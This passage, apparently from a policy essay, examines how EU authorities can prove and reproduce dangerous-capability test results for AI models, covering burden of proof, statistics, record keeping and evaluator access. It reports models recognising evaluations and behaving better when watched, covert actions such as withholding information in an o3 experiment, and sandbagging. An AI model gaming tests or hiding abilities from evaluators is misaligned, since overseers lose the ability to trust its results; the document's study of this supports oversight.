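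These documents can make an official's job more like the Workado case. A signatory's report on a model must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions in which those reasons would no longer hold. If a provider writes that its filter blocks 99 per cent of hacking requests, the official can test that figure. A much lower result would be good evidence that the provider's assessment was wrong, though it would not prove a systemic risk.

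### Why failure proves less than success

A model that breaks into the mock network without a shortcut has shown that it can do so. Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound on the model's capabilities. Failure does not set an upper bound, because the model might have succeeded with better prompts, better tools or further training.

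The same model can score very differently depending on the tools and working method it is given. On a 2024 benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, and it exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. GPT-4 Turbo is now long out of date, but the example is still useful because the model itself did not change. A test measures only performance, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes as successfully showing an ability, as distinct from competence, which is having it.

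A provider can also dispute a finding that the model succeeded if the evaluator first trained it further on hacking exercises, because the result then measures what the model can do after that training. This is a fair test for a model whose weights anyone can download, since criminals could train it in the same way. It is less fair for a model that customers can reach only through the provider's website, unless the claim concerns what would happen if somebody stole the weights.

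If testers fail to find a dangerous ability, that is still evidence that the model lacks it, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to find the ability if it existed. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has the ability, and that testers would find it 90 per cent of the time if it did. If they fail, the probability that the model has it falls to 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4 per cent. If they would find it only half the time, the probability falls to about 11 per cent. Barnett and Thiergart are right that failure cannot rule the ability out, but a regulator could reasonably treat a 2.4 per cent chance very differently from an 11 per cent chance.

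The 90 per cent figure is the weak point in this calculation. Evaluators could estimate it by training a model to hide an ability and seeing whether another team finds it, although a planted ability may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

The problem is more manageable when the danger comes from human misuse, because the evaluator only has to find what the attackers in the scenario could get the model to do, not everything it could ever do. The code requires evaluators to at least match those attackers' skill at elicitation and the tools that customers are likely to use. A provider could then support a limited claim, such as "a lone criminal with €10,000 could not do this with today's tools", though new tools can make that claim out of date. If the danger comes from a model acting on its own, there is no attacker for the evaluator to match, and Barnett and Thiergart say it is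 unclear how anyone could currently justify a claim of full elicitation.

### Who benefits from an inconclusive test

An authority that bears the burden of proof has no case on capability if testers fail to elicit the ability. It cannot argue that better testers might have succeeded, because the EU court rejected that sort of conjecture in *Pfizer*. It can test again with more effort, which is legitimate if the claim is that the model can do the task at all, since one real success is enough even after 50 failed set-ups. If the claim is about how often the model succeeds, relying on the best of 50 set-ups is misleading because its score is probably due in part to luck, so the evaluator should run that set-up again on fresh tasks.

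This burden rewards a provider that tests its own model half-heartedly. The authority can respond by proving that the testing fell below the state of the art, which makes the model's true limit irrelevant.

If the provider bears the burden of proof, it needs more than the same failed test. It must also show that the test covered the right threats, that the tasks were a good proxy for them and that the elicitation was adequate. Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish these assumptions where safe, and outside experts to review the reasons for them. Development would stop if the evaluations revealed too much danger or if the reasons were inadequate. For high-risk systems, they want the assumptions to hold with "very high probability".

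This would count a provider's silence against it, which the ordinary burden of proof does not. But Barnett and Thiergart think that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, especially for autonomous models. Their rule would in effect ban those models, whatever the test results. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of more powerful AI, so they may not see this as a defect. A legislature could choose a ban openly, but a court would have more trouble with one written as a rule of evidence, because it would have to ask whether a requirement that no firm can meet is proportionate.

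Mukundan and colleagues offer the more workable principle that whoever relies on an inference must justify it. An authority relying on 12 successes would have to show that they matter outside the laboratory, and a provider relying on 40 failures would have to show that its testers could have found the ability. Mukundan and colleagues also warn against making people disprove unsupported claims about themselves. That warning has less force for a large AI developer, which usually knows more about its model than the authority does. Even so, an official should not treat a provider's weak test as proof that its model is dangerous.

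Where the evidence supports only part of a claim, they would permit only the use that the evidence supports. An authority could apply this rule to its own orders. If the model breaks into networks only without its filter, the result is a reason to require the filter but a poor reason to withdraw the model.

### When the model recognises the test

A reassuring result is weaker still if the model may have known it was being tested. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), several developers' 2026 system cards, the reports they publish with new models, describe models speculating in their written reasoning that they were in a test. Anthropic found more signs of this awareness in one model's internal activity than in its written reasoning. When it suppressed such signals in two of its models, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

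An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI on o3, an older OpenAI model, gives an idea of the size of the effect. When the researchers edited the model's reasoning as it worked to remove remarks about being tested, the rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An official who saw only the 13.2 per cent figure would have underestimated the problem by almost half.

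The earlier calculation assumed that testers would bring out the ability in 90 per cent of the models that had it. If such models also recognised the test and held back in four cases out of ten, that figure would fall to 54 per cent. A model that did not show the ability in the test would then have about a 10 per cent chance of having it, instead of 2.4 per cent. Running the same test another 40 times would reduce sampling error but would not correct for models holding back, because a model may recognise the test every time.

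A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens proof of a capability much less than it weakens proof of what the model tends to do. A model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, even if it believed the network was a mock-up. The provider's argument that the model thought it was in an exercise matters when the claim is about the model's tendencies.

Apollo Research recommends assuming that, when evaluators see only a model's inputs and outputs, the model is always aware of being tested and this awareness materially affects the test. Apollo has an interest in that conclusion because its business is testing models and it is arguing for deeper access to them. The assumption is also too strong as a rule of proof, because the size of the effect varies and researchers can sometimes measure it, as the o3 experiment shows. A more reasonable rule would expect a provider that relies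 on a model's good behaviour in a test to report how often the model suspected it was being tested, and how it behaved when evaluators reduced that suspicion. The code already requires signatories to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators.

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed US emissions tests because their software recognised the tests. The Environmental Protection Agency said the software used signs such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure to distinguish a laboratory test from road driving. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the excess was hard to attribute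 to road driving in general. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. It admitted to the deception in September 2015, after regulators found that the update achieved little and refused to certify its 2016 diesels.

The road measurements revealed a difference that Volkswagen had to explain, and its explanations failed. The measurements did not prove that the company had cheated, but US law banned "defeat devices", which weaken emission controls in normal driving, so regulators had a specific offence to prove. The AI Act contains no such ban for models. A model can also come to recognise tests without anyone programming it to, since Apollo describes this as a by-product of its growing ability to reason about its situation. If a model behaved worse in use than in tests, the difference would be evidence that the provider's evaluation was inadequate, but it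 would not by itself prove intent or negligence.

Checking test results against real use is also harder for an AI model than for a car. A car produces exhaust on every trip, but few customers ask a model to break into a network, and those who do are unlikely to report the result. The comparison is more practical for behaviour that occurs in everyday work, such as an agent concealing its mistakes or exceeding its permissions. An evaluator could compare how often this happens in records of real use and in tests built from the same kinds of task. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation makes it harder for a provider to recognise the Commission's tests, by letting the Commission require the provider to switch off logging that would track them. The model may still recognise a test from the task.

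## Making the result repeatable by others

Even a well-designed test can give a different result the next time someone runs it. A provider facing an order will want to know whether the result was a fluke, and a judge will want to know whether anyone besides the authority can obtain it. Others can check a result in three ways. They can rescore it by regrading the transcripts, which are the full records of the instructions the model received and everything it wrote and did. They can rerun the same test on the same model snapshot. They can also run a fresh test, with their own tasks and software, to see whether they reach the same conclusion.

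Rescoring is the easiest check because it doesn't require access to the model. In the example of the mock company network, a second grader who reads the 40 transcripts should also count 12 successes. If the second grader counts nine, someone has made a mistake, and the parties can argue over the disputed transcripts one by one. Both graders must see the same material. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, used AI judges to rate the engineering maturity of 30 AI agents. When the judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 ratings stayed the same. When the evidence changed, only 11 of 22 stayed the same.

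A rerun will probably not produce exactly 12 successes, because the model's behaviour varies by chance. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) therefore defines reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation, and does not require identical outputs. Evaluators still have to set a numerical limit, before the rerun, on how far its result may differ. Otherwise, the authority can claim that eight successes confirm its result, while the provider claims that they refute it.

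A fresh test that agrees with the original gives the strongest support, since two teams working separately are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the second team may have built a harder network, and the parties would again be arguing about which network better resembles real companies' networks.

The kind of claim determines which check matters most. If the authority claims only that the model can break into the network, one genuine success is enough, so the provider does best to challenge the transcript. If the authority claims that the model succeeds more than a certain percentage of the time, it needs a result that holds up when the test is rerun, and preferably on a new test as well.

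### What makes a result move

Language models choose each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Their outputs can still vary at temperature zero, partly because providers' servers process requests in batches, according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). NAAIMES is an international network of government AI institutes whose members include the UK, the US and the EU. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured the variation over 60,000 runs of six AI agents. An unchanged agent's benchmark score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, and setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate this variation.

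Results on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 out of 1 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. Small random differences, such as which application the agent opens first, can lead it to take entirely different steps.

When a law sets a threshold, this kind of variation can change the outcome for the provider. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness* (2026) reports ten evaluations of one unchanged agent on the same 20 games. The scores ranged from 43.4 to 55.4, with a mean of 48.5. If a law had restricted agents that scored above 50, an official who saw only the best run would have had grounds to restrict this agent, although its mean score was below the limit.

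Prompts, tools and computing budgets also affect results, though not always as much as evaluators expect. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government institutes ran hacking tests on two models, E and F. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect on the overall success rate. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) produced almost no extra successes. But removing the Python programming tool multiplied token use on one benchmark by 13 for Model E and by 120 for Model F. Under a tight budget, removing it might have caused many failures. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, also warns that a low budget could hide what a more capable model can do.

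Graders can shift a result in one direction. In the part of the same exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two AI judges disagreed with human graders about 23 and 28 per cent of the time and were more lenient for most languages. Human graders differ too. According to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, reviewers in an earlier exercise found room for interpretation even with detailed guides and within a single language.

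These mistakes may not cancel out. Suppose a model succeeds in 60 of 400 attempts, or 15 per cent, and the grader misjudges one transcript in ten. The grader will reject 6 of the 60 successes but accept 34 of the 340 failures, so it will count 88 successes, or 22 per cent. Rerunning the evaluation with the same grader would repeat the error, but rescoring the transcripts with a better grader would expose it. On the mock network, software can check whether the model fetched the marked file, which removes much of this problem.

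The provider may also change the model, its servers or its filter without telling the evaluator. NAAIMES warns that two companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one stores the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power. In a lending example from Han (2026), *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, a routine model refresh moved an applicant's score by only 0.0092, enough to cross the approval threshold, and an auditor with only the new model could not reproduce the original refusal. Han adds that fixing the version number of a hosted model does not preserve everything around it.

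In a safeguard evaluation, the authority may want the provider to make changes. If the provider strengthens its filter after seeing the result, a rerun with no successes is good evidence that the repair worked, but it does not show that the original result was wrong.

### Twelve successes against a 20 per cent threshold

Suppose a law allows an order only if a model succeeds in more than 20 per cent of attempts. Twelve successes in 40 attempts is 30 per cent. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval is about 17 to 47 per cent, slightly wider than the approximate range given earlier. The interval includes 20 per cent, so the test does not show at this level of confidence that the model's true rate exceeds the threshold. A model with a true rate of exactly 20 per cent would still succeed 12 or more times in about 9 per cent of such tests.

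An authority that needs strong proof should run more attempts. With 120 successes in 400 independent attempts, the range narrows to about 26 to 35 per cent, all of it above the threshold.

But suppose the evaluator obtained those 400 attempts by building ten mock networks and running the model 40 times on each. Some networks will be easier than others, so attempts on the same network will tend to have similar results. Statisticians measure this similarity with the within-task correlation, ρ. It is 0 if attempts on the same task are no more alike than attempts on different tasks, and 1 if every attempt on a task has the same result. The correlation increases the variance of the overall success rate by a factor called the design effect:

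design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of attempts per task. With 40 attempts per task and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8. The 400 attempts therefore provide only as much information as 400/8.8, or about 45, independent ones. The range widens to about 17 to 45 per cent, and the proof fails again.

Running the model more often on the same ten networks would hardly help, because any number of attempts on them is equivalent to at most 10/0.2 = 50 independent ones. Spreading the 400 attempts over 40 networks, ten on each, would be better. The design effect would then be 2.8, the effective sample size about 143, and the range about 23 to 38 per cent, which is above the threshold. Computing would cost about the same, but somebody would have to build 30 more networks.

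The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, but real tests show this pattern. Seah and colleagues gave their two models ten attempts at each of 79 hacking tasks from the Intercode benchmark. Depending on the model, between 43 and 51 per cent of the tasks had the same result on all ten attempts. If every task had offered the same 70 per cent chance of success, fewer than 3 per cent would have. The uncertainty in the success rate also stopped falling after about five attempts per task, as expected if further attempts added little new information. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of a coding agent gave the same pass or fail result on 16 of 32 test items and mixed results on the other 16. The agent's overall quality score, which also counted other things, barely changed.

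The correlation matters because the official wants to draw a conclusion about company networks in general. For a claim about only these ten networks, 400 attempts would be plenty. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, warns in *New Report* that common ways of analysing benchmarks can confuse different notions of performance and misstate the uncertainty. The underlying publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), shows how to separate the sources of variation and estimate each item's difficulty. An official should ask for that analysis before relying on a large number of attempts.

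Honest laboratories will often disagree when they run small tests. If two laboratories each make 40 independent attempts with a model whose true success rate is 30 per cent, their results will differ by 15 points or more about 18 per cent of the time. The provider's laboratory could therefore count six successes and the authority's 12 without either having made a mistake. If the two tests were equally sound, the fairest response would be to combine them. The combined success rate would be 18 in 80, or 22.5 per cent, with a range of about 14 to 33 per cent, so the authority still would not have shown that the model exceeds the threshold.

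How far apart two laboratories' results should be also depends on whether the second laboratory reruns the first one's test or builds its own. Suppose the first has made 40 attempts on each of ten networks, and the correlation is 0.2. If the second reruns the test on the same ten networks, the two results should be within about 6 points of each other 95 per cent of the time. If it builds ten networks of its own, that limit rises to about 19 points. Close agreement on a rerun is therefore good evidence that the first laboratory ran its test properly, but it does not show whether the ten networks happened to be easy.

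Proving a result close to the threshold takes many repeated tests. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that, on a 500-task coding benchmark, evaluators need about nine runs to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. If a model's true success rate were 22 per cent, an evaluator who made 1,650 independent attempts would still have only about an even chance of obtaining a range entirely above 20 per cent. An authority that can choose its threshold should consider how much testing results near it would require.

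### The record to keep

Nobody can rescore or rerun a test without adequate records. NAAIMES recommends keeping most of the records an authority would need. A legal case also requires showing that nobody has altered the files.

| Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Snapshot identity | Exact model version, the company serving it, known server settings, and which filters were on |
| Configuration | Prompts, tools, temperature, reasoning effort, time and token limits, and the version of the test software |
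| Full transcripts | Every input, output and action in the test environment, with times |
| Grader instructions | Scoring rules, the identity or version of the grader, and the grader's own logs |
| Failed and discarded runs | Every attempt, including trial runs, and the reason for each exclusion |
| Custody log | Who held, opened or copied the files, when, and what they changed |

The snapshot is easiest to preserve when the developer publishes the model's weights. The evaluator can store the files and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters even one character. If the model runs only on the provider's servers, the authority depends on the provider to keep the right version. The authority could require the provider to preserve the files and record their hash. It could also run a small, fixed set of tasks before and after the main test, which might reveal a large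 change in the model but would probably miss a small one. Recorded settings may not reveal a change either. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness* had identical recorded settings for all ten evaluations but could not rule out hidden changes on the provider's side between August and September 2026.

Discarding runs can change the result. Suppose the evaluator actually made 60 attempts, of which 12 succeeded, and threw out 20 failures because of faults in the mock network. The success rate is 30 per cent for the remaining 40 attempts but 20 per cent for all 60, which does not exceed the threshold. There may be a good reason to exclude attempts that a fault has spoiled. In the joint exercise, according to UK AISI, the models ran into faults on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. But the evaluator has to apply the same rule to successes. If three of the 12 successes involved the same faults,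 removing them too leaves nine successes in 37 attempts, or about 24 per cent.

NAAIMES recommends that evaluators label their logs so that readers can tell debugging, tuning and final runs apart. It also recommends recording every setting that testers tried and abandoned, which would show whether a reported score was the best of many.

Test files need a custody log, like those routinely kept for physical evidence such as blood samples, because anyone with access can alter them without leaving a visible mark. The test software could compute a hash of each transcript as soon as the run ends and send it to an outside body, which would record the time. Anyone could later recompute the hash to check whether the transcript had changed. The hash would not prove that the original transcript was accurate, so the authority would also need to show that its software recorded everything. Bisconti and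 Galisai recommend tamper-detecting logs with synchronised clocks and a record of who did what.

A discrepancy in the joint exercise shows why a published summary is a poor substitute for the full record. Seah and colleagues report that higher temperatures reduced Model E's success rate and did not affect Model F's, while UK AISI's summary reports the reverse. The detailed results by temperature support Seah and colleagues, so the summary probably swapped the labels. Such a mistake is harmless in a research summary, but an order that relied on it could target the wrong model and seriously harm its provider.

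### The crash-test dummy in court

The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit faced a dispute about repeatability in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). The US road safety agency had ordered carmakers to fit restraints that protected people without any action by them, which in practice meant airbags. Carmakers had to prove compliance by crashing cars with dummies inside and measuring the forces on the dummies. The law required safety standards to be "stated in objective terms".

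The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that the agency had enough evidence to require the restraints, but it struck down the part of the standard that specified the dummy. The specification allowed the neck to be anywhere from very stiff to very flexible, and the neck's stiffness affected the forces on the head. It also left too much freedom in the construction of the head and chest. As a result, two dummies could both meet the specification and give different results for the same car.

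The court defined an objective test as one "capable of producing identical results when test conditions are exactly duplicated". It also required a rational procedure and readings from instruments instead of people's opinions. A manufacturer faced substantial penalties if its cars failed, and without such a test it could not know whether the agency would reproduce its results.

Like many AI evaluations, the dummy began as "a research tool", and the engineering committee that wrote its specification warned that people should use it only as a guide. The agency replied that it was the best available and promised a better one later. It also offered not to penalise a carmaker if its results differed from the agency's because of the dummies. The court called this offer "illusory", because agency officials would still decide whether the carmaker had tested properly and why the results differed.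 It sent the matter back to the agency for specifications that would ensure "comparable results among testing agencies", and postponed the requirement until a reasonable time after the agency issued them.

Judge Miller dissented in part. Miller thought "objective" meant only "measurable", and that the law applied the word to the safety standard, not to the equipment for checking compliance. Miller also thought the majority had indefinitely delayed a device that promised to save lives. The delay was long, and a later court, in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, wrote that the 1972 rule had "foundered both in the courts and in Congress".

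The ruling does not bind European courts, and it depended on a word that the AI Act does not apply to model evaluations. It also concerned a general rule that carmakers had to design for in advance, whereas an AI evaluation usually leads to a decision about one model. If a court took the demand for identical results literally, no test of a language model would pass. An authority can much more easily follow the instruction to produce comparable results, because it can state how much variation it expects and show that other laboratories' results stay within that range.

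The fairness argument also applies to AI. A provider that has to assess its own model needs to know how the authority will test it. NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, so a provider that has signed the code could reasonably ask why the Commission should meet a lower standard. The authority's best answer to a *Chrysler* argument would be a written procedure that a second laboratory has already followed successfully. "Best available" did not satisfy the Sixth Circuit, although the judges might have been more lenient about an urgent order than a permanent rule.

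### What accreditation would add

Courts and regulators often rely on laboratories that a national accreditation body has assessed under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Assessors examine a laboratory's staff, methods, equipment and records, and accredit it for particular kinds of test. The standard requires the laboratory to validate its methods, evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements, protect the items it tests and keep records that would allow someone to repeat the work. The laboratory must also monitor its performance against that of other laboratories where suitable comparisons exist.

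If laboratories were accredited, a judge would not have to examine basic laboratory practice in every case. A laboratory that followed the standard would be much less likely to lose transcripts, fail to record which filter was on, or report a result such as 30 per cent without a range. It could still make mistakes, and accreditation would not settle whether breaking into a mock network was the right thing to measure.

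Some of the standard's requirements do not fit AI testing well. Laboratories calibrate scales against reference masses, but there is no reference model with an agreed level of hacking ability. The closest substitute may be an old model with published weights, which a laboratory could test alongside each new model to check that the old one still gets its usual score. Laboratories also normally hold the item they are testing, whereas many AI models remain on the provider's servers.

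Elicitation is harder to accredit. A chemist can follow the same validated procedure for thousands of samples, but AI evaluators have to tune their prompts and tools to each model. Bisconti and Galisai want tests that independent laboratories can carry out with similar results, but that also leave room for new techniques and threats. In expert red teaming, two competent testers may find different weaknesses in the same filter. An assessor can check the testers' training and records but shouldn't expect their results to match.

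Agreed methods are also still scarce. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES completed its first guidance in July, but it does not cover agent tests, safeguard tests, expert assessments, tests of what models tend to do, or human uplift studies. It therefore excludes a test in which an agent breaks into a mock network, although NAAIMES says many of its recommendations would still apply. NAAIMES plans to pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

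Accreditation could start with the parts of an evaluation that already resemble ordinary laboratory work, such as running a fixed test, grading the transcripts and storing the evidence. Experts who improvise could explain their choices in writing, and other experts could challenge those choices. Requiring accreditation for everything now would either exclude the most useful tests or push laboratories towards tests that are easy to repeat but from which the authority learns little about the danger.

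### What government institutes have compared so far

Government AI institutes have begun to test models together. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same three benchmarks on Llama-3.1 405B, according to NIST. The benchmarks covered mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that the testers met every week and recorded their choices of prompts and settings, so that they could compare approaches and discuss how the differences affected results. They knew that some of the benchmarks were probably too easy, but they aimed to learn how to test together.

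A second exercise, in early 2025, covered ten languages. Singapore ran all the tests, while Australia and Japan independently ran the Mandarin Chinese and Japanese tests to see whether the computing environment affected the results. Singapore's institute concluded that running tests on common infrastructure made joint work more efficient and effective. Common infrastructure removes accidental differences between testers, but a fault in the shared software can then affect everyone's results in the same way.

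The third exercise, whose results were published in July 2025, tested Models E and F. It also included some rescoring, with Australia, Japan and Korea checking Singapore's grading of the English transcripts. For the hacking tests, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran a baseline with common settings, then each varied different settings. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms the AI Office's part in these tests, which is relevant experience for a body that can now enforce the AI Act.

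This comparison would still not satisfy a court. The main statistical model in Seah and colleagues' report accounts for temperature, prompts, tools and token budgets, but not for which institute ran the test, so it cannot show how much the three institutes' results would have differed under the same procedure. The tests also used public benchmarks and older models, and the institutes wanted to improve their methods, not to reach a finding about a provider.

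Other collaborations provide even less evidence of repeatability. When the American and British institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Dividing the work let them test for more risks, but where only one institute had tested for a risk, there was no second result to compare.

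Some participants are also less able than others to repeat a test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined all three published exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya contributed new fraud tasks to the third exercise, but there is no record that it ran any models. Adan and colleagues caution that this may have been an agreed division of labour. They also found that the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to notice the mistakes had little control over the scoring. They recommend giving each participant direct access to the models and letting it keep using the datasets and tools it helped build.

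An exercise designed to support enforcement could use a model with published weights, so that every institute tested an identical snapshot. Each institute would follow the same written procedure on the same 40 mock networks without seeing the others' results, and would then rescore a sample of the others' transcripts. The spread between institutes would give a court a measure of how much the choice of laboratory affects the result. A provider would struggle to dismiss results of 28, 30 and 33 per cent from three institutes as one laboratory's error, but if the results were 15, 30 and 45 per cent, the authority would need to find out why they differed before it issued an order based on any of them.

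## Choosing the evaluators and keeping testing apart from deciding

A provider that can't fault a test may still object to the people who ran it. An evaluator who recently worked for a rival, or hopes to work for the provider, has a reason to bias the result. In an EU case, the Commission itself chooses the evaluator, decides how much of the model the evaluator can see, and then decides what to do about the result. Articles 2 to 4 of the Implementing Regulation cover access and the choice of experts, but no article in the regulation separates the people who test a model from the people who rule on the provider's objections.

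### How much access the Commission can demand

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons when it requests access to a model. Under Article 2 of its Implementing Regulation, the decision requesting access must also specify the technical means, tools and components required, and set a deadline. The decision can also set minimum speeds, which matter because a slow connection could make a test of 400 attempts take weeks.

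Access can begin with the application programming interface (API), through which customers' software sends requests to a model. It can extend to source code, model weights, the computers that host the model, and the power to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. The article gives the full access that the provider's own employees have as an example rather than an upper limit.

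How much access an official needs depends on the claim. The API is enough for a claim about what customers can do. A claim about the model's underlying ability requires a version without the filter, and a claim about what thieves could do with a stolen copy usually requires the weights. If evaluators suspect that the model recognised the test and held back, they need to see its reasoning or internal activity.

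The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, supported the broad list when the Commission consulted on a draft. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, explains the Institute's support by citing METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance by the model, and that it lacked information needed to interpret the results. Uuk also wanted the Regulation to guarantee access to model versions without safeguards. The final text doesn't mention such versions, but employee-level access should cover any that the provider's staff can use.

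Companies saw the same list as a threat to their trade secrets. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer, communications and internet firms, called the proposed access unlimited and disproportionate. It wanted any access to the model to be a last resort after documents had proved insufficient, and preferably through an API. BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued that evaluators don't need the weights because they can work in a secure environment that the developer controls. It also wanted to delete the power to "modify" the system's state because it feared that officials could alter a live model.

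BSA has a good point about custody, because an evaluator can often train or inspect a model on the provider's computers without taking a copy, and a second copy gives thieves another target. But deleting the power to modify models would rule out experiments like the one on o3, which depended on editing the model's reasoning. The Commission could address most of the concern by making such changes only to a separate copy that no customer uses.

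### Turning off the provider's logs

Testing on the provider's computers may also let the provider watch. The Commission can therefore require the provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. Uuk supported this power because a provider that monitors the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. The logs could also reveal held-out test questions.

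CCIA Europe replied that providers need logs to meet their cybersecurity duties under Article 55, and that data protection or financial regulators may also require them. BSA added that without logs a provider can't check whether evaluators used their access only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe suggested controlled test environments and confidentiality commitments instead, while BSA suggested a logging protocol that both sides agree on in advance.

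Disabling the logs also weakens the evidence. If the provider later argues that the Commission tested the wrong version, the only record of the 40 attempts will be the Commission's own. A sealed log could solve much of this problem. The provider's system would record the test but encrypt the record immediately, and an outside body would hold the key until the Commission sent its preliminary findings. Someone would have to check that the provider's staff could not read the data before encryption, and the timing and volume of requests might still reveal that a test was under way. But where a sealed log would protect the test adequately, the Commission would struggle to show that disabling the logs was "necessary".

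### Who can test for the Commission

The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. Article 4 lets it find experts through a public call, and it can keep a list of suitable candidates and choose from that list without another competition. It can also hire evaluators under the EU's general financial rules, or directly appoint members of the Scientific Panel.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had with any provider, including the one under test, over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. If they did, some of the most experienced evaluators, such as Apollo Research, would be excluded because they have worked with developers.

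Uuk notes that other EU agencies are stricter. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority makes its experts declare interests from the past five. Yet Uuk did not want the AI Office to copy these rules immediately, because there are so few qualified evaluators. Under Uuk's proposal, evaluators could come straight from a developer until August 2028, provided they had no current ties. After that, a conflict of interest involving any general-purpose model provider in the previous 12 months would exclude them. Uuk also proposed a 12-month ban on joining a provider after an evaluation. The final text contains no such ban, so an evaluator could clear a model and immediately go to work for its developer.

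The Commission changed several other provisions between the March draft and the final July text. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes the March draft at length.

| Provision | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of access | No necessity test, according to BSA | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Provider's logs | Commission may have them disabled and removed | Commission may have them disabled |
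| Contracts with providers | Previous 12 months | At least the previous 12 months |
| Declaration of interests | None required, according to Uuk | Required, including relevant family interests |
| Provider's objection to an expert | No formal right, according to CCIA Europe | Written observations |
| Panel members as evaluators | Direct appointment | Direct appointment |

The right to submit observations is the industry's clearest gain, though a modest one. It applies to experts "appointed" to a case, so the Commission does not have to consult the provider before appointing them. To have an expert removed, the provider must meet the "manifestly and unequivocally prove" standard, and even then the Commission "may" end the appointment but does not have to. The removal clause also cites the wrong paragraph, but a court would probably overlook the error. If an expert's circumstances have materially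 changed, the Commission needs only "serious doubt" about the expert's independence to act. A provider that learns of an expert's new contract with a rival would therefore do better to frame its objection as a change of circumstances.

If an official keeps an expert of doubtful impartiality because the provider can't meet the removal standard in Article 3, the Commission might still lose in court. In *August Wolff* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice annulled restrictions that the Commission had imposed on a hormone cream. The lead scientific assessor worked for the German medicines agency, which had already refused to renew the cream's authorisation and was in litigation with the manufacturer over that refusal. The manufacturer did not have to prove that the assessor was biased, only that the procedure left room for legitimate doubt. A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI evaluation.

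CCIA Europe's objection to using panel members raises a similar doubt. The Commission can appoint as evaluator a member who voted for the alert behind an investigation, and that member may want the test to prove the alert right. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the panel, protects the panel's work but not the evaluation. If work as an evaluator could compromise a member's current panel task, the Commission must give that task to someone else. An alert needs a majority of the panel, so up to half the members may not have supported it, and the Commission could choose its evaluator from among them.

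### Who picks, pays and removes

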